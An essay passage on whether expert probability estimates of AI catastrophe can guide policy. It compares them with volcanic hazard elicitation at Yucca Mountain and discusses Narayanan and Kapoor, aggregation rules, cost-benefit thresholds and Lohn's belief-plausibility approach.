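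Analysts can sometimes estimate the probability of a rare disaster from the frequency of smaller ones. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the example of asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can work out from them how often a large one should happen. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers doing the same with deaths caused by AI and finds too few to establish a trend. Any trend would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe current AI, not the future systems people worry about.

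### Rates that change slowly

Volcanic rates barely change in 10,000 years, but AI companies replace their systems and safeguards every few months. An expert who knew today's risk exactly would still have to guess how it will change. This makes the interview (step 6) harder, because the expert has to estimate a whole path instead of one rate. In an invented example, three experts agree that the risk of catastrophe this year is 0.1%:

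| What the expert expects | Chance of catastrophe over 25 years |
|---|---|
| The annual risk halves every five years | 1% |
| The annual risk stays the same | 2.5% |
| The annual risk doubles every five years | 14% |

If a survey asks only for the 25-year figure, the three seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is, when they disagree only about the trend. An interviewer could distinguish these two kinds of disagreement by asking for the risk in several individual years.

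### Estimates that change the risk

Publishing a volcanic hazard estimate has no effect on the magma, but publishing an estimate of AI risk may change what governments and companies do. Suppose a panel puts the risk at 20% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act, and thinks they have a 30% chance of acting. Its overall estimate is

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%

If the published estimate alarms governments enough to raise their chance of acting to 70%, the risk falls to 9.5% and the estimate is out of date. A high estimate could also raise the risk by persuading investors that AI is powerful and worth more money.

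The comparison fails at step 1, defining the question, which has to specify what the experts should assume people will do. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains why this is difficult. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid as if nobody would try to deflect it, and climate scientists can describe a future without efforts to cut emissions. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable partly to sell them.

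Reports of an estimate from September 2026 show how easily an estimate's assumptions get lost. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a post that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted the post but gave the deadline as 2030. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", a condition that does not appear in the two sentences Shendruk quoted. The condition matters because an estimate that assumes poor safeguards shows how much could be gained from better ones, while an estimate that already allows for good safeguards does not.

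The panel in the example could avoid the problem by publishing its 20% and 5% separately. Neither figure changes when governments react.

### A list of what could go wrong

A repository is a fixed site with a limited number of ways for waste to escape. DOE's analysts could list the events and processes that might release waste, and the NRC's staff could review the list and ask for additions. There is no agreed list of the ways an AI catastrophe could happen, which makes decomposition (step 3) less reliable.

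Even the basic terms are loose. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

In the volcanic case, the hazard was magma entering the tunnels, the exposure was the people living nearby, and the vulnerability was how badly the released waste would harm them. Benthall objects that "AI" is too vague a term for the hazard, and asks which outcomes count as "similarly bad" to extinction.

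Organisers can add a leak term, a guessed probability for unlisted routes, but the estimate may depend mostly on that guess. Suppose a detailed model puts the risk at one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the model has missed something important, in which case the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the guess. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that error in the assessment often dominates when risks are small and poorly understood. They add that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong.

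### A limit to compare with

DOE had to compare the volcanic panel's result with a single NRC threshold, so anyone could check whether the choice of aggregation formula (step 8) affected the decision. Estimates of AI catastrophe usually have no such threshold, so nobody can say whether the difference between a median of 2% and a mean of 13% matters.

Readers then judge an estimate by their own standards. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, cited her 15% estimate of the chance of doom as a sign of optimism about technology. They would call someone an optimist only if the estimate were about 1,000 times lower.

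### Where the contrast is too sharp

The repository panels also had weaker evidence than these differences suggest. The volcanologists had a long record with few recent events, an incomplete list of buried volcanoes, and rival models to weigh. Their estimate was uncertain by a factor of about 100. The legal standard also changed after the 1996 panel had finished, when the court struck down the standard's time limit.

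The WIPP teams were in much the same position as an AI panel, because they had to predict human choices and had no similar cases to study. Some parts of the AI question resemble the volcanic one. Computer break-ins, for example, are common enough to produce useful statistics. Treating all repository questions as different from all AI questions is therefore misleading. Repository regulators used an elicited probability for the volcano and a fixed scenario for the driller, and an AI regulator could divide its questions in the same way.

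### Should the probabilities inform policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. Induction uses the frequency of similar past events, as car insurers do. Deduction uses a reliable model of how the event comes about. Subjective estimation relies on the forecaster's judgment. They conclude that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are guesses, because there are no similar past events and no reliable model of how it would happen. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put this risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

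They object to governments using forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, but not to forecasting as research. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people an explanation, and an unexplained guess is not good enough.

A forecaster's track record cannot replace the explanation when risks are tiny, because it would not reveal a habit of exaggerating them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Larger probabilities require far fewer forecasts: by their formula, detecting a forecaster who never goes below 10% would take about 10,000 under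 the first rule, which a large group could collect.

The volcanic study suggests that their three categories are less separate than they look. The experts counted past eruptions (induction), used geometry to work out which dikes would reach the tunnels (deduction), and weighted the competing models by judgment. NRC staff accepted the result. So using some subjective judgment does not by itself make a number unfit for policy. It matters more how much the number depends on judgment, and estimates of the probability of AI extinction depend on it almost entirely.

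Others object to publishing the numbers at all. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes giving a P(doom), or "probability of doom", as making up a number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, worries that the public will assume an expert's figure is based on data, and wants AI researchers to explain the dangers without giving figures. This would avoid false precision, but officials would still have to decide how much to spend on reducing the danger.

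Their decision implies a probability whether or not they state one. Suppose a government can spend $8 billion on a safeguard that would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, that the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, and that the government normally pays up to $10 million to prevent one death. The safeguard is worth buying if

p × 0.1 × 800 million × $10 million > $8 billion

or if p is above one in 100,000. A government that accepts the other figures and refuses to pay is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

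Deciding whether a policy is justified takes more than an estimate of p, the probability of catastrophe. In Knight Columbia's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a policy's effects are uncertain in direction as well as size. They think restricting AI to a few companies could make a catastrophe more likely, in which case no value of p would justify the restriction. But this is also a forecast, and a commenter on their earlier essay asked how they could be confident of it if the risk is so hard to estimate.

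Forecasts of how much an action would help deserve as much scrutiny as forecasts of the risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) considers whether mathematicians should work on AI safety, and notes that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives on average. That is 0.1% of everyone alive, so the cut must be 0.1 percentage points. To achieve it, mathematicians would have to remove about a quarter of the risk if the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is right, or a thirtieth if the AI specialists' 3% is.

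Narayanan and Kapoor also separate "speculative" risks, where the true risk may turn out to be zero, from risks such as nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold. Their example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also class the risk of AI systems catastrophically defying their makers' intentions as speculative.

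The AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid AI progress, rejects the distinction in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI is harder to forecast but calls the difference one of degree. It also warns against treating great uncertainty as evidence of safety, as some people did with COVID-19 in early 2020. But COVID-19 is one case chosen with hindsight, and the group itself mentions a counterexample, the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing.

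Yucca Mountain is a better test of how to handle a speculative risk. The possible buried volcanoes to the east were speculative in this sense, and DOE settled the question by drilling. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to pay for research that reduces uncertainty, so the two sides nearly agree on this point.

Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the opposing camp found more common ground in 2025. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they supported independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and agreed that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They could do so without agreeing on a probability, because these measures help whether the risk is large or small.

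Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a survey median alone cannot justify an expensive restriction. But if a policy is worthwhile only when the risk is high, officials have to judge whether the risk is high, and they will judge more honestly from a documented range of estimates and reasons than from an unstated guess.

### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests asking experts for more than a probability. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. "Plausibility" is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it will not. Suppose a die has a star on one face, two blank faces, and three faces that nobody has seen. The belief that a star will come up is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6, and the gap between them is ignorance about the three unseen faces.

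Lohn works through a case with two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. Suppose that each has evidence against a catastrophe for the whole of the remainder, 85% and 80%. The analyst multiplies the experts' figures in pairs:

- both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- they contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

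Yager's rule counts the contradictions (29%) as ignorance, so catastrophe has a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 3% + 29% = 32%. Dempster's rule discards the contradictions and rescales the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03 ÷ 0.71 = 4.2%.

The results change a great deal if the experts meant something else by the remainder:

| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
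|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The experts do not know | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against, but the analyst thinks each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Evidence against, but the analyst thinks each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |

An analyst who has only the 15% and the 20% cannot tell which row applies, so Lohn wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

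The answers could clarify old disagreements. In the 2023 debate, the sceptics started at a probability of 0.1% and the concerned participants at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics thought they had substantial evidence against one and the concerned group thought that almost nothing was known. In that case, the groups would need to discuss the evidence for safety, because they already agreed about the evidence for danger.

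To make this comparison, Lohn converts the figures into a probability by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence for and against. An expert who assigned 1% to evidence for catastrophe, none to evidence against and 99% to ignorance would get a probability of 100%, which is absurd. Asking experts for the probability separately is safer.

Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. When experts have read the same papers, their shared evidence should not be counted twice, so Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which is related to the geometric mean. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange and conflicting results, and that experts have less practice estimating belief than probability.

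### How the repositories used bounds

Waste analysts also used pessimistic assumptions and sensitivity analyses to avoid single best estimates where they could. Sandia published two of the reports Lohn cites on these methods, in 2002 and 2003, and one covers probability boxes, which set upper and lower bounds on a whole distribution. But the final test at Yucca Mountain used an average dose, so DOE could not replace every probability with a range.

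Bounds work best when there is a limit to compare them with. In an invented example, a panel puts the chance of a major AI-assisted attack on a country's power grid next year at 1% to 20%, and the chance that such an attack would cause a month-long national blackout at 0.1% to 5%. Multiplying the two lowest figures and the two highest gives an overall range of 0.001% to 1%. If the regulator's limit is 2%, the risk is acceptable even at the top of the range and the experts can stop. If the limit is 0.1%, they need to narrow at least one of the two estimates.

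Geological evidence put an upper bound on the frequency of volcanic events, but no comparable evidence puts a low upper bound on the probability that future AI systems will cause human extinction by 2100. An honest upper bound might exceed any limit a government was likely to set.
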